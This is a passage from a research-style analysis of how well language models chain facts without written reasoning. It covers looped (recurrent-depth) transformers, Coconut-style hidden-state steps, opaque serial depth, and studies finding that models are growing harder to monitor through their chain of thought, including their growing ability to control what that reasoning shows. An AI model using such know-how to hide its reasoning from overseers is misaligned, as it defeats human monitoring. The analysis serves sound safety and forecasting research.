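The most serious difference is that the airport question is easier to guess. Guessing works less than 5% of the time on Greenblatt's questions. Most surnames have between four and ten letters, so a model that has understood only the last part of the airport question can narrow the answer to about seven elements. A blind guess among seven is right 14% of the time, so Astra's 20% on the longest version (four out of 20) is very weak evidence that it ever completed that chain. The 62% and 70% are much too high to come from this kind of guessing.

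Few international airports are named after inventors, so a model might take another shortcut, guessing a likely name from "airport" and "inventor" and ignoring the rivers. If Astra had done only that, the longer versions should have been about as easy as the Belgrade one. The fall from 100% to 20% suggests that it was using the earlier part of the question, or at least that the earlier part interfered with its answer.

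Repeating one question also can't replace asking many different ones. Fifty runs on the Ulm version show that Astra gets that question right about 62% of the time, give or take 7 points, but they provide almost no evidence about how it would do on other chains of the same length.

Several other conditions for a comparable score are also missing. The published results don't include each model's score on the single facts, so Sol may have failed some chains because it didn't know a fact. They don't include a score with CoT either. The prompts contained no worked examples and no filler, and some questions depend on spelling, which is a different skill from recalling facts. Nobody ran GPT-4, Opus 4 or Gemini 3 Pro on the same questions, so the two sets of scores have no older model in common.

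The test does support a comparison between two models under the same conditions, and the gap between them is large. It also bears on the four-hop questions, on which every model that Greenblatt tested scored at or near chance. Less than a year later, Astra was completing at least one four-hop chain more often than not. A forecaster would have been wrong to treat the earlier near-chance scores as evidence of how far away the ability was.

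### The mathematics time horizon

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests models before release, gave Astra math competition problems that it had to answer in a single forward pass. AISI used the results to estimate Astra's no-CoT time horizon at 50% success.

OpenAI's system card reports the result as 30.9 minutes for Astra, 8.6 times Sol's 3.6 minutes. AISI warned that Astra's figure might be too high because the model may have seen some of the problems and their answers in training. AISI also had limited time for the tests.

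A later account gives slightly different numbers. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a report that AISI published in December puts Astra at about 40 minutes and the models it had tested before at 6 minutes or less. This account is second-hand, and both numbers are estimates of how long strong competition students would take. The rise is then at least 6.7 times, so both accounts show a very large jump. Combining Sol's 3.6 minutes from the earlier account with Astra's 40 from this one would inflate the rise to 11 times.

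An 8.6-fold rise is about 3.1 doublings. METR's time horizons for software tasks, on which models may reason as much as they like, have doubled every 131 days since 2023. At that pace, 3.1 doublings take about 13 months. Sol was also released in 2026, so the two releases were less than nine months apart, which implies a doubling time of under three months. A forecaster who started from Sol's 3.6 minutes and assumed even METR's rapid pace would have expected about 15 minutes at most by September.

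In May 2026, AISI published an analysis of how the oversight of AI systems was likely to erode. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several of the properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening in its tests. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that some are weakening "faster than we anticipated". So the May analysis predicted the right direction, but at least some of the changes came faster than it predicted. It can't be scored more precisely because its forecast was in words.

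#### Could the jump be contamination?

Competition problems circulate online with their solutions, and a model that has memorized an answer can produce it immediately. The researcher who wrote the airport questions at first suspected that memorization explained Astra's mathematics result, and wrote new questions partly to test this. Astra's large lead on the new questions made the researcher much less suspicious.

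That is reasonable but indirect. New questions about rivers and airports show that Astra's unwritten reasoning really improved, but they don't establish that its time horizon in mathematics is 30 minutes rather than, say, 15. Math problems written after Astra's training ended and timed on human competitors would settle whether the 30-minute figure is right.

Later research from OpenAI gives a reason to expect a real jump. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that reasoning without a chain of thought improves as the base model's perplexity falls. A base model is one that has finished pretraining but not the later stages of training, and perplexity measures how poorly it predicts text. Some architectural changes also helped, including running some layers more than once, as Astra does.

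If that is right, release date was a weak predictor. When one company makes an unusually large improvement in a single release, a trend line fitted to release dates will be too low, and the forecaster can't know this from earlier dates. Here the projection got the direction right but underestimated the pace.

#### Minutes of mathematics and hops of recall

AISI's figures can't be combined with Greenblatt's December 2025 mathematics results, because Greenblatt reported the share of 907 mostly easy problems that each model got right, while AISI reported time horizons in minutes. Converting one to the other would require an estimate of how long each of the 907 problems takes a human, and the two sets of problems would have to be similar. Other researchers have also measured time horizons without CoT, using their own problems and prompts, so AISI's figures are only part of the evidence on how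 fast these horizons are growing.

A forecaster also can't convert the time a problem takes a person into a number of hops. Astra solves half of the math problems that take a strong student 30 minutes, but it usually fails a chain of five lookups that takes an informed person two minutes. The student may spend most of those 30 minutes trying approaches that don't work or doing long calculations. A model might recognize the right approach at once, or work on several parts of the problem in parallel. Neither helps much with a chain of facts, because each lookup depends on the one before. The mathematics result is good evidence that unwritten reasoning improved sharply in 2026, but a forecaster can't derive a two-hop score from it.

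### What a direct test would take

The forecast was that the best model of September 2026 would score 68% on Greenblatt's two-hop questions with filler (range 51% to 91%). None of the three checks confirms or refutes it. Astra's results on the airport and physicist questions suggest that a score in the upper part of the range is more likely than one in the lower part, but this is a judgment based on different questions.

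A tester would generate about 300 new questions with Greenblatt's code, which produces the same mix of templates, and run them on Astra with filler counting to 300. The tester would also run Gemini 3 Pro on them. If Gemini scored near its old 60%, the new questions would be about as hard as the old ones, and the tester could plot Astra's score on the trend line. If Gemini scored 50% or 70%, the tester would know that something about the questions or the prompt had changed.

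The forecaster has to decide beforehand whether Astra counts, because the forecast assumed no change in architecture and Astra's repeated layers are a change. Otherwise, if Astra scored 95%, one person could say that the forecast was too low and another that it didn't apply. The forecaster should report the miss either way, and also compare the forecast with the best standard transformer available at the time.

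The latest model in the three checks is the Astra model of September 2026. They don't cover GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, though no-CoT results for those models may well exist. Outsiders may find such tests harder to run with each generation. Google didn't let Greenblatt turn off Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning, OpenAI doesn't plan to let users turn off Astra's, and the researcher who tested Astra expected trouble getting Claude models not to reason at all. Developers and institutes such as AISI, which test models before release, are better placed to run the questions, and their scores would be more useful if they also published the prompt and the single-fact results.

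## Judging how far more layers and more data can carry the trend

In an ordinary transformer, which runs each layer once per forward pass, the two-hop trend can continue only if something keeps growing, most obviously the number of layers or the amount of training text. Experiments on small models give rough estimates of how much of each a longer chain needs. By those estimates, the number of layers has grown too slowly to explain much of the recent progress, and growth in training text alone would add a hop only every one to three years.

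### How many layers a hop takes up

In the simplest account, each hop uses its own block of layers, so a model with twice as many layers can chain twice as many facts. Biran and colleagues recorded the average layer at which the bridge entity and the final answer first became readable for two-hop questions that each model answered correctly.

| Model | Layers | Bridge readable | Answer readable | Answer's position in the stack |
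|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 14.1 | 44% |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 13.5 | 38% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 16.2 | 51% |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 16.9 | 42% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 13.5 | 42% |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 30.7 | 38% |

The bridge appeared at layer 9 in the smaller Llama 3 model and at layer 27 in the larger one. It would have appeared at about the same layer in both if a lookup took a fixed number of layers. The larger model seems to have spread the same two lookups over more layers instead of finishing them early and leaving room for a third.

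The extra layers also didn't stop second hops from starting too late, which was still common at 80 layers. Patching a later state back into an earlier layer corrected up to 58% of the 80-layer model's failures, compared with up to 47% for the 32-layer Llama 3 model. Having more pairs of layers to try inflates the deeper model's figure, so the problem isn't necessarily worse in deeper models.

The block account fits chains of three or four hops even less well, because of the early answers Liu and colleagues found there. The table gives their results for the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model on MQuAKE questions. The last column, calculated from their counts, is the share of questions the model got right among those where it knew every fact in the chain.

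| Hops | First bridge readable | Final answer readable | Right, if it knew every fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Layer 4.6 | Layer 10.1 | 59% |
| 3 | Layer 4.1 | Layer 4.6 | 41% |
| 4 | Layer 5.6 | Layer 4.2 | 41% |

The model can hardly have made four dependent lookups by layer 4, so it probably recalled a likely answer directly for many of the four-hop questions. The last column also suggests this, because this small model did as well on four hops as on three. If every hop used up layers, accuracy should keep falling as the chain gets longer. Gemini 3 Pro, a far stronger model, was near chance on Greenblatt's four-hop questions, which offer fewer shortcuts.

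The layer numbers are only approximate. The two studies used different questions, and Liu and colleagues found the bridge about four layers earlier in the same model. They also tested only two models, with 6 and 8 billion weights. Still, a forecaster can't work out how many layers a hop needs from questions that a model can answer without making the hops.

### What a longer chain costs a small model

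Yao and colleagues avoided that problem by training small models on profiles of invented people linked by relations such as "instructor" and "teacher", and on questions like "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" They tested the models on questions they had left out of training.

In one experiment they varied the number of layers, with enough training questions for a 12-layer model to succeed at each chain length.

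| Layers | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 13% | 25% |
| 3 | 96% | 55% | 38% |
| 4 | 97% | 100% | 83% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 95% |

Accuracy passed 90% at three layers for two hops, four layers for three hops and five layers for four hops, so each extra hop took about one more layer. At that rate, an 80-layer model could fit dozens of hops. If every hop instead took 27 layers, as the first did in the 80-layer Llama 3 model, it could fit about three. This range is too wide to forecast from, but it is possible that today's models use their layers inefficiently and could chain more facts without getting deeper.

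Yao and colleagues also proved that the number of layers must grow with the number of hops, at least for some sets of relations. The proof treats the model as a channel with limited capacity. In their questions the relations come first and the person's name comes near the end, so a model processes the relations before it knows whom the question is about. Everything it has worked out about them must then reach the last four tokens through attention. With L layers, H attention heads per layer and internal states of d numbers at p bits each, attention can deliver at most 4LpdH bits. Some sets of relations allow at least 1.5ᵏ different results from chains of k hops, and telling these apart takes more than k/2 bits. Therefore 4LpdH must be at least k/2, which gives

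L ≥ k / (8pdH)

The bound is far too loose to use in a forecast. For the smallest GPT-2, with a width of 768, 12 heads and 32-bit numbers, the denominator is about 2.4 million, so the theorem requires only one layer for any chain anyone would test. The proof also assumes that the person named in the question doesn't affect which tokens the model attends to. The experiment with two to five layers is better evidence of what small models need.

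Training data grew much faster than layers. On a larger set of 500 people and 20 relations, the researchers increased the number of training questions until accuracy on new questions passed 80%.

| Hops | Possible questions | Training questions that sufficed | Share of possible questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% |
| 4 | 16,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 13% |

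Each extra hop required ten times as many training questions. Accuracy also rose abruptly, from 6% with 1,000,000 four-hop questions to 100% with 2,000,000, so a forecaster plotting accuracy against data would have seen almost no improvement until the last doubling.

The number of training questions needed grows mainly because there are 20 times more ways to combine relations with each hop, not because the chain is longer. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation in each of the first two positions, a model learned four-hop questions from the original 20,000. On a smaller set of people and relations, larger versions of GPT-2, with up to 774 million weights, needed as many questions as the smallest one.

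Teaching two-hop questions first, then adding three-hop and finally four-hop ones, reduced the number of four-hop questions needed from 2,000,000 to 100,000. Each added hop still multiplied the data needed by 2 to 2.5.

These factors give a rough idea of how fast more text could lengthen the chain. Sheffield and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation used to train leading models has grown fivefold a year. They also cite a widely used rule that the most efficient way to use more computation is to increase data and weights in equal proportion. Training computation is roughly proportional to data times weights, so each grows by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, a year. At that rate, data takes nearly three years to grow tenfold and a little over one year to grow 2.5-fold.

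This estimate is only an illustration. Ordinary text is not a list of questions, and people ask about some combinations of relations far more often than others, so a real model doesn't need examples spread evenly over all of them. But if the estimate is roughly right, a jump of two hops within a year needs another explanation.

### Whether a model must first see facts combined

More text may help only if it contains the right kind of practice at combining facts. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* describes an experiment with 100,000 invented people, each with six facts such as a birthday and an employer, plus one friend and one enemy. Everyone appeared in biographies that gave each fact singly, but only one group also appeared in text that joined two facts, such as the birthday of someone's friend. The researchers then trained the model further on questions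 about three-quarters of that group and tested it on the remaining quarter and on everyone else.

| Training text that joined two facts | Two-hop accuracy, people in such text | Two-hop accuracy, people never in such text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% |
| Sentences that name the friend | 2% | 2% |
| Sentences that leave out the friend's name | 54% | 1% |
| Both kinds, as sentences and as database-style entries | 76% | 1% |

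In the first row the model recalled 97% of the single facts for both groups, so it wasn't missing the knowledge. Enlarging the model from 124 million to 774 million weights didn't help with the second group. Three-hop accuracy stayed at 1% or 2% in every version, even for people whose two-hop questions the model usually got right. None of the training text joined three facts, and training on two-fact combinations did not carry over to three.

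The second row is a reason to doubt that more web text will solve the problem. Sentences that named the friend barely helped the model answer when the name was missing. Ordinary writing usually names the person in the middle, as in "her husband, the physicist Pierre Curie, was born in Paris". If large models learn the way these small ones did, much of the text that joins facts would be of this less useful kind.

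The paper concludes that a model can chain facts about a person only if that person appeared in joined text during pretraining. Experiments by Zhang and colleagues in August 2026 show that this conclusion is too broad. Their models needed practice only with the second fact, and eventually chained the two even when training had never combined the first fact with anything.

The experiment with friends could not have revealed this difference because the people in it had friends only within their own group. Every two-hop question about the second group therefore needed a second fact that the model had never used as the second hop.

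A model doesn't always need practice combining the second fact with others. A looped version of Zhang and colleagues' model, which ran its layers twice, correctly answered 84% of the questions in which neither fact had been combined with another in training. The need for such practice therefore seems to come from the ordinary transformer's fixed order of layers, not from a gap in the training text.

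A result from a model pretrained on real text fits the narrower rule. Balesni and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B sometimes chained an invented first fact with a real second one, but stayed at chance when both were invented. Ordinary text may well have given the model practice at using the real fact as a second hop, which it never had with the invented facts.

For an ordinary transformer, the useful quantity may be the number of facts that training text uses as a second step. Training text often uses a country's capital this way, but rarely the element with atomic number 86. Scores on a fixed set of questions would rise as more text covers more of these facts, then rise more slowly as only the rarest remain.

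These results all come from small models and invented facts. Leading models are much larger and read long documents in which related facts appear near each other. The friends paper acknowledges that it is still unknown whether such documents can replace sentences written to join the facts. Gemini 3 Pro scored 60% on chains that few documents spell out, which suggests that large models need less explicit practice than these small ones did.

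### Measuring depth without counting layers

Layer counts are a poor measure of whether models have become deeper, because developers can divide the same computation into layers in different ways. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead used circuit depth, a measure from the theory of computation. It is the number of operations along the longest path from input to output when the computation is broken into simple operations on at most two numbers each.

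Steps that can run at the same time count as one, so adding eight numbers in pairs takes seven additions but has a depth of three. In a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output, the three stages have depths of 2, 4 and 3, so the total depth is 9.

Opaque serial depth is the depth of the longest stretch of computation between one readable point and the next. For a model that writes ordinary tokens, that stretch is one forward pass. Strictly, it is the depth of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. Nobody can find that circuit for a large network, so published figures are upper bounds. They bound how many steps in a row a model could take, but they are not evidence that it learned to take that many.

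In September 2026 Redwood Research published an approximation for standard transformers:

depth ≈ layers × (4⌈log₂ width⌉ + ⌈log₂ context length⌉ + 17)

The brackets ⌈ ⌉ round up to a whole number. Width is the length of each token's internal state, and context length is the number of tokens in the input. The logarithms appear because each layer consists mostly of large sums, and a sum of n numbers has a depth of log₂ n. Of the 17, the sums inside each attention head account for 7, the extra width of the feed-forward step for 2, and smaller operations for the other 8.

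Take a model with 80 layers, a width of 8,192 and a context of 131,072 tokens. Since 8,192 is 2¹³ and 131,072 is 2¹⁷, each layer has a depth of 4 × 13 + 17 + 17 = 86, and the whole pass has a depth of 80 × 86 = 6,880. Changing one number at a time shows which of them matters:

| Change | Depth | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6,880 | |
| Eight times the context | 7,120 | 3% |
| Twice the width | 7,200 | 5% |
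| Twice the layers | 13,760 | 100% |

Doubling the width roughly quadruples the number of weights in each layer but adds only 5% to the depth. A developer can therefore build a much larger model that can take only slightly more steps in a row.

For the smallest Gemma 3 model, the approximation gives 1,976, close to the 1,954 that Sheffield and colleagues counted operation by operation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues get 4,490 for the same model because they allow a narrower set of basic operations. A trend in depth has to use one method throughout, because a change of method could look like a doubling or halving of depth.

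### How little depth has grown

Sheffield and colleagues found that depth in open-weight models has risen roughly with the fourth root of the number of active weights (those a model uses for any one token). Active weights should grow with the square root of training computation, so depth should grow with the eighth root of computation. If computation grows fivefold a year, depth grows by about 22% a year (5^(1/8) ≈ 1.22) and doubles every three to four years.

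Even that may overstate recent growth, since Redwood Research sees no significant increase in open models over the past few years. By its count, no open model that reasons in writing has a depth above 17,000. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3 stand out for their depth per layer. Most of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's depth comes from a normalization step that repeats many times on 16 numbers and has no learned weights. That step can't look up a fact, and Sheffield and colleagues treat the high figure as a flaw in their measure. Kimi-K3's extra depth comes from a different form of attention, and they consider it a real, moderate increase.

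Closed models are harder to judge. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that the depth of the company's current leading models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. No comparable statement is available for Claude Opus 4 or Gemini 3 Pro, the other two models on the two-hop trend line.

If depth grew by a factor of 1.22 a year, it would have grown about 1.7-fold between GPT-4 and Gemini 3 Pro, while the odds of a right answer on Greenblatt's two-hop questions rose 14-fold. The mismatch is clearer in the last six months of that period, when depth would have grown by about 11% but accuracy rose from 31% to 60% on two-hop questions and from 7% to 34% on three-hop questions. If the number of hops were proportional to depth, going from two hops to three would require 50% more depth, which would take about two years at that rate.

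A small increase in depth could still matter if a model were just short of the layers it needed. In Yao and colleagues' experiment, going from three layers to four raised three-hop accuracy from 55% to 100%. But that is a much larger proportional increase than going from 80 to 89, and a large model would have to be close to the threshold on many different questions at once for the extra layers to help much. Depth is more likely to have been a minor contributor than the main one.

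### Where the gains may have come from

One possible explanation is that larger models store facts in more places. If the layers that look up the second fact have their own copy of it, the model no longer depends on a copy in layers that have already run. Experiments on how much information small transformers can store support the idea that a model must learn a fact twice to use it in two-hop questions. Storing second copies takes more weights but no extra layers, and the number of weights has grown much faster than the number of layers.

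Better training data may also explain part of the trend. Deliberately or not, developers may have used more text in which facts serve as the second step of a chain, or put the text in a more helpful order, as in Yao and colleagues' staged training. They can also train for the skill directly. Sheffield and colleagues describe a 2024 method that teaches a model to fold several written reasoning steps into one forward pass without adding layers. Developers of closed models rarely say whether they use such methods.

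OpenAI's finding that reasoning without CoT improves as a base model gets better at predicting text is compatible with all of these. A forecaster can infer from it that general improvements in pretraining also improve this ability, but not how they do so.

Some of the apparent gain may come from better recall rather than better chaining. Gemini 3 Pro's lead over Opus 4 nearly disappeared on easier facts, so much of it could be due to better recall of award winners. Filler, such as counting to 300, is a weaker explanation for the gap because it raised both models' two-hop scores by 14 points.

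Finally, a developer may have changed the architecture without announcing it. If a trend line includes such a model, the effect of a one-off design change would look like part of the trend over time.

Open models could help narrow this list because their depth has changed so little. A tester could run Greenblatt's questions on several open models of nearly equal depth from different years, and check each model's recall of the single facts. Any rise in latent composability among them could not come from depth. If the rise were largest for facts that training text often uses as second steps, practice would be the likely cause. If it followed the number of weights regardless of the fact, extra copies would be more likely.

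The answer would affect forecasts for two hops less than those for longer chains. Two-hop accuracy can probably keep rising toward its ceiling in an ordinary transformer without extra layers, because more weights and better data can both raise it. For three or four hops, the number of combinations to practice multiplies and each added lookup has fewer layers left to run in, so a forecaster should fit those chains separately and expect them to lag.

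## Adjusting for models that reuse their layers

An ordinary transformer gets deeper only when its developer adds layers, and developers have added them slowly. A looped transformer runs some of its layers several times to produce each token, a technique known as recurrent depth. Its depth can double or triple from one release to the next, and a trend line fitted to ordinary models can't predict when that will happen or how much it will matter.

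### One block, many loops

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained a looped model called Huginn, with 3.5 billion weights, on about 800 billion tokens of text. It has only eight layers: two opening layers, a block of four that repeats, and two closing layers. To produce a token, it goes through these steps:

1. The opening layers turn the input into internal states, e.
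2. The model creates a random starting state, s₀.
3. The block combines e with s₀ to produce s₁, then combines e with s₁ to produce s₂, and so on for r loops.
4. The closing layers turn the last state into probabilities for the next token.

The third step, written as a formula, is

sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁)

where R is the four-layer block. Its weights are the same in every loop, and only the state it receives changes. The block also receives e again each time, which keeps the process stable.

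A pass with r loops applies 2 + 4r + 2 layers. One loop gives 8 layers and 32 loops give 132, more than the 80 layers of a Llama 3 model with 20 times as many weights. The model runs all the loops before it produces a token, so they count as one forward pass, and an immediate answer from a looped model is still a no-CoT answer.

Looping could remove the main obstacle in the Tesla question, where the model retrieves 86 too late to use the layer 8 weights that map it to radon. A model that runs its 32 layers twice reaches layer 8 again with 86 in its internal state.

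Looping a model's layers saves weights but not computation. Raschka, who writes textbooks on building language models, gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model that runs 22 layers twice. It needs about as much computation as a model with 44 different layers but stores only half as many layer weights. Another open model, Ouro-Thinking 2.6B, runs 48 layers four times, for a total of 192.

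The number of loops limits how many steps a model can take in a row, but a model may not use every loop. In one of Geiping and colleagues' failed training runs, the model learned to ignore the state from the previous loop, and it predicted text no better with 32 loops than with one. In the final version of Huginn, whoever runs the model can set the number of loops, or the model can stop once another loop barely changes its prediction. With the second method, it used on average 3.5 more loops per token on questions about moral scenarios than on high school mathematics. A tester therefore has to record the number of loops along with the score.

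### Passing hidden states from token to token

Coconut, a method that researchers at Meta published in 2024, also lets a model compute for longer without writing. It feeds the model's final internal state back into the first layer as the next input, in place of the token an ordinary model would have just written. The model can take many such steps before it returns to readable text.

A looped model repeats layers at the same position in the text, so the text gets no longer. In Coconut, each step runs the normal number of layers and adds a position. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer*, a 2026 comparison of these designs, lists looping as using no extra context length and Coconut as using more as the number of steps grows.

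Redwood Research multiplies in both cases. The opaque serial depth of a looped model is the depth of one loop times the number of loops, and for Coconut it is the depth of one pass times the number of unwritten steps. For an invented model with 40 layers, that gives:

| Design | Layers applied between readable tokens |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 40 |
| All 40 layers run three times | 120 |
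| Coconut with 100 unwritten steps | 4,000 |

A looped model with few loops may be no deeper than an ordinary one. In Redwood Research's example, a developer replaces a 120-layer model with one that runs 60 layers twice. Coconut, by contrast, has no natural limit on depth. If a developer lets the model take 1,000 unwritten steps, the chain is 1,000 times as deep as one pass.

Some models output readable tokens and also pass a hidden state to the next step. Raschka describes one from August 2026, the full-bandwidth transformer, that mixes each token's final hidden state into the input for the next token. Its output looks like ordinary text, but the model can carry unwritten results from its last layer back to its first. In a base model with 1 billion weights, this shortened the written reasoning on mathematics problems without lowering accuracy. The shortening disappeared after instruction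 tuning.

### Looped models on multi-hop questions

The best evidence that looping helps models chain facts comes from small models and invented facts. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) trained four-layer models on 40,000 facts and about 274,000 two-hop questions. They left 5% of the facts out of the two-hop training questions, so the models saw them only individually, then tested the models on two-hop questions built entirely from those facts.

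The model that ran its four layers once failed completely. With two loops it learned to answer the two-hop questions after about 7,000 passes through the training data, and with four loops after about 2,000. An ordinary eight-layer model, which does the same amount of computation as four layers run twice, never scored above zero, however long it trained. Its internal states on the test questions did contain the bridge entity, but it couldn't complete the second hop.

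So the looped model could do something the ordinary model of equal depth couldn't, because reusing the weights makes a fact stored in any layer of the block available again in the next loop. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' result for their own looped model.

Looping doesn't always work so well. *DiscoLoop*, a 2026 paper on looped models, found that a plain looped transformer used its second loop to combine the facts but was far from perfect outside its training distribution. *DiscoLoop* then tested whether the model would do better if the state passed between loops looked more like a token embedding, the form in which the model receives words. Shi's experiments on ordinary models point to the same weakness, since the second lookup often fails when the bridge is in an unfamiliar form.

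Looping may also reduce the number of training examples a model needs. In Yao and colleagues' larger experiment, an ordinary model learned three-hop questions from 200,000 examples. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), the Ouro paper, repeated this set-up with 100,000 and 140,000 examples, and the models with more loops learned faster and scored higher.

#### How many hops does a loop add?

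Kohli and colleagues also trained models on progressively longer chains, adding a hop each time a model reached 95% accuracy and stopping when it no longer could.

| Loops in training | Layers applied | Longest chain learned | Layers per hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 24 | 13 hops | 1.8 |
| 7 | 28 | 16 hops | 1.8 |
| 8 | 32 | 16 hops | 2.0 |

More loops generally let the model follow longer chains, and each hop took about two layers, but the eighth loop added nothing. Training with a varying number of loops, up to eight, worked better than always using eight.

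The researchers could also add loops after training. The model trained with eight loops had learned chains of up to 16 hops, and with extra loops it managed up to 24. Beyond a certain point, though, more loops made the answers worse, a problem the researchers call overthinking. The right answer's lead over the runner-up grew at first and then shrank.

The model trained with a varying number of loops needed over 1.3 million training steps to learn chains of up to four hops, and then very few more to reach 19. If large looped models learn in the same way, scores on short chains will be of little use for predicting when scores on long ones will jump, and a smooth curve could miss the jump.

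These models were trained only on a few thousand facts about 200 entities. A model trained on the internet probably stores many facts in several layers already, so it would gain less from running the layers again.

#### Looping doesn't store more facts

A looped model has fewer weights than an ordinary model of the same depth, and the number of weights largely determines how much a model can memorize. Raschka describes experiments from June 2025 in which looped models stored nearly the same amount of information as ordinary models with the same number of weights, but did better at multi-step mathematics.

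Huginn's results only partly support this. Its score on a set of science questions rose from 38% to 49% when the prompt included a relevant fact. Geiping and colleagues took this as a sign that Huginn reasons well but has memorized less. But two of the ordinary models in the same comparison gained slightly more, so Huginn's gain may have little to do with looping.

If looping does improve chaining without improving memory, raw accuracy will understate its effect, so testers should report latent composability for looped models.

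### What OpenAI's statement about depth allows

Two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, The Information reported that the model used recurrent depth. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) quotes Greenblatt as saying that, if true, this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that others also feared it was a step toward models with opaque reasoning.

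OpenAI did not confirm the report at the time. Raschka thought it was very likely true because looping had done well in earlier studies. Pachocki blamed "confused reporting" for the alarm, and in the same response he said Astra's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

That rules out anything like Coconut with hundreds of unwritten steps, if Pachocki was counting the whole stretch between readable tokens. It doesn't rule out looping. A developer starting with as many layers as GPT-4 could double the depth by running all of them twice, half of them three times or a fifth of them six times. As Raschka notes, the developer could also use twice as many ordinary layers.

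A doubling would be a large step, since ordinary models would take three to four years to deepen that much at the rate Sheffield and colleagues expect. It would also roughly match the results on the chains of facts where Astra managed four or five hops and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, managed two or three. But this is weak evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how deep Sol is, and the Llama results gave little reason to think that hops grow in proportion to depth.

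In Kohli and colleagues' experiment, a looped model beat an ordinary model of equal depth. If Astra loops, it might chain facts much better than GPT-4 even at the same depth, because it could use the facts in its early layers a second time. Pachocki's statement implies a limit on how many steps Astra can take in a row, but not on how much it gains from reusing its weights.

### A test of long calculations

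After Astra came out, an independent tester measured how many dependent steps OpenAI's models could take without writing any of them down. Each question gave starting values for four variables and a list of about twenty operations, such as b = b − d followed by d = a + 1, and asked for the final value of one variable. The model had to reply with a single number, and the tester checked that it had used no reasoning tokens.

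At 50% success, Astra could handle calculations about four times as long as Sol could, and about seven times as long as GPT-4 could. Sol was therefore only about 1.75 times ahead of GPT-4 after more than three years of releases. The much larger gain from Sol to Astra is what one would expect from a change in design. A sevenfold gain is also hard to explain by depth alone if Astra is at most twice as deep as GPT-4.

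The tester later found that Astra could predict the results of some long single-variable tests by statistical tricks, without taking every step. Multiplication and division make this easier because they produce some results far more often than others. They can also hide mistakes. For example, 17 and 19 both give 3 when divided by 5 and rounded down, so a model with the wrong intermediate value can still give the right answer.

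The tester then wrote two new versions, one using only variable swaps and the other using addition, subtraction and exclusive or, which compares two numbers bit by bit. Every model scored lower on these, and Astra's lead shrank to about threefold. So the tricks explain some of the original gap, but not most of it.

The new versions still don't measure serial steps perfectly. Two swaps in a row amount to one rearrangement of the variables, whatever their values are. A model could merge neighboring swaps in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, and so on, processing 32 swaps in about five rounds. Nobody has shown that Astra does this, but if it did, it would need far less depth than the length of the list suggests. The tester considers the best measure to be the version that mixes addition and XOR on a single variable, whose steps are much harder to merge this way.

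The test covered only OpenAI's models, because Anthropic's service blocked the requests to Claude. The test is good evidence that Astra does something in one pass that earlier OpenAI models could not, but weaker evidence about why. GPT-4 may have used only a small part of its depth, in which case a better-trained model could take several times as many steps with the same number of layers.

### Better pretraining as the rival explanation

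OpenAI's November 2026 study examined how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training on text generated by other models affect how easy a model's written reasoning is to monitor. The researchers tracked two abilities that make monitoring harder: reasoning without CoT, and controlling what the CoT shows (controllability).

The study linked reasoning without chain of thought to better text prediction. It also found that reinforcement learning and model-generated text could increase controllability. The researchers concluded that models will become harder to monitor as scaling makes them more capable.

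This supports Pachocki's remark in September that CoT monitoring was getting harder "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". Only OpenAI's researchers can compare the company's unreleased base models. But Pachocki is one of the study's senior authors, and OpenAI had been publicly defending Astra's design, so outsiders would learn more from a replication on open models. The study also counts architecture among the causes, so it doesn't rule out the opposing view.

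Redwood Research says the cause of Astra's reduced monitorability is unclear, but that the public evidence is consistent with greater depth from architectural changes being a significant contributor. Raschka gives depth less weight, crediting most of Astra's success to better training methods and data, with looping helping a little. Raschka also argues that more capable models have always needed less written reasoning because they make fewer mistakes and backtrack less.

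These explanations overlap, because looping can itself improve how well a model predicts text. Raschka cites a September 2026 study that compared looped and ordinary models at equal computation per token and about equal numbers of weights. It estimated that the looped models needed 7% to 18% less training computation to predict text equally well. If Astra loops, some of what looks like better pretraining could come from the looping.

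Looping may also help in ways that text prediction doesn't measure. Kohli and colleagues cite an earlier experiment, with 250 billion training tokens, in which looped models reasoned better than ordinary models of the same depth but were worse at memorizing and at predicting text. A forecaster who relied on text prediction alone would have underestimated how well those models reasoned.

Comparing an ordinary and a looped base model that predict text equally well could separate the explanations. If the looped model is clearly better at joining facts it knows, looping adds something beyond better text prediction. If they score about the same, text prediction ability is enough to explain how well they join facts. OpenAI may have the models to do this, and academic groups could do it at a smaller scale.

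For now, the fairest reading is that better pretraining raised Astra's abilities generally, and that looping probably added to its gains on chains of facts, where the mechanism is clear and the small-model results are strong. There is less reason to credit looping for the mathematics time horizon, which depends less on retrieving facts in a fixed order. Nobody has published enough to estimate what percentage of the gains came from either cause.

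### When loops share memory

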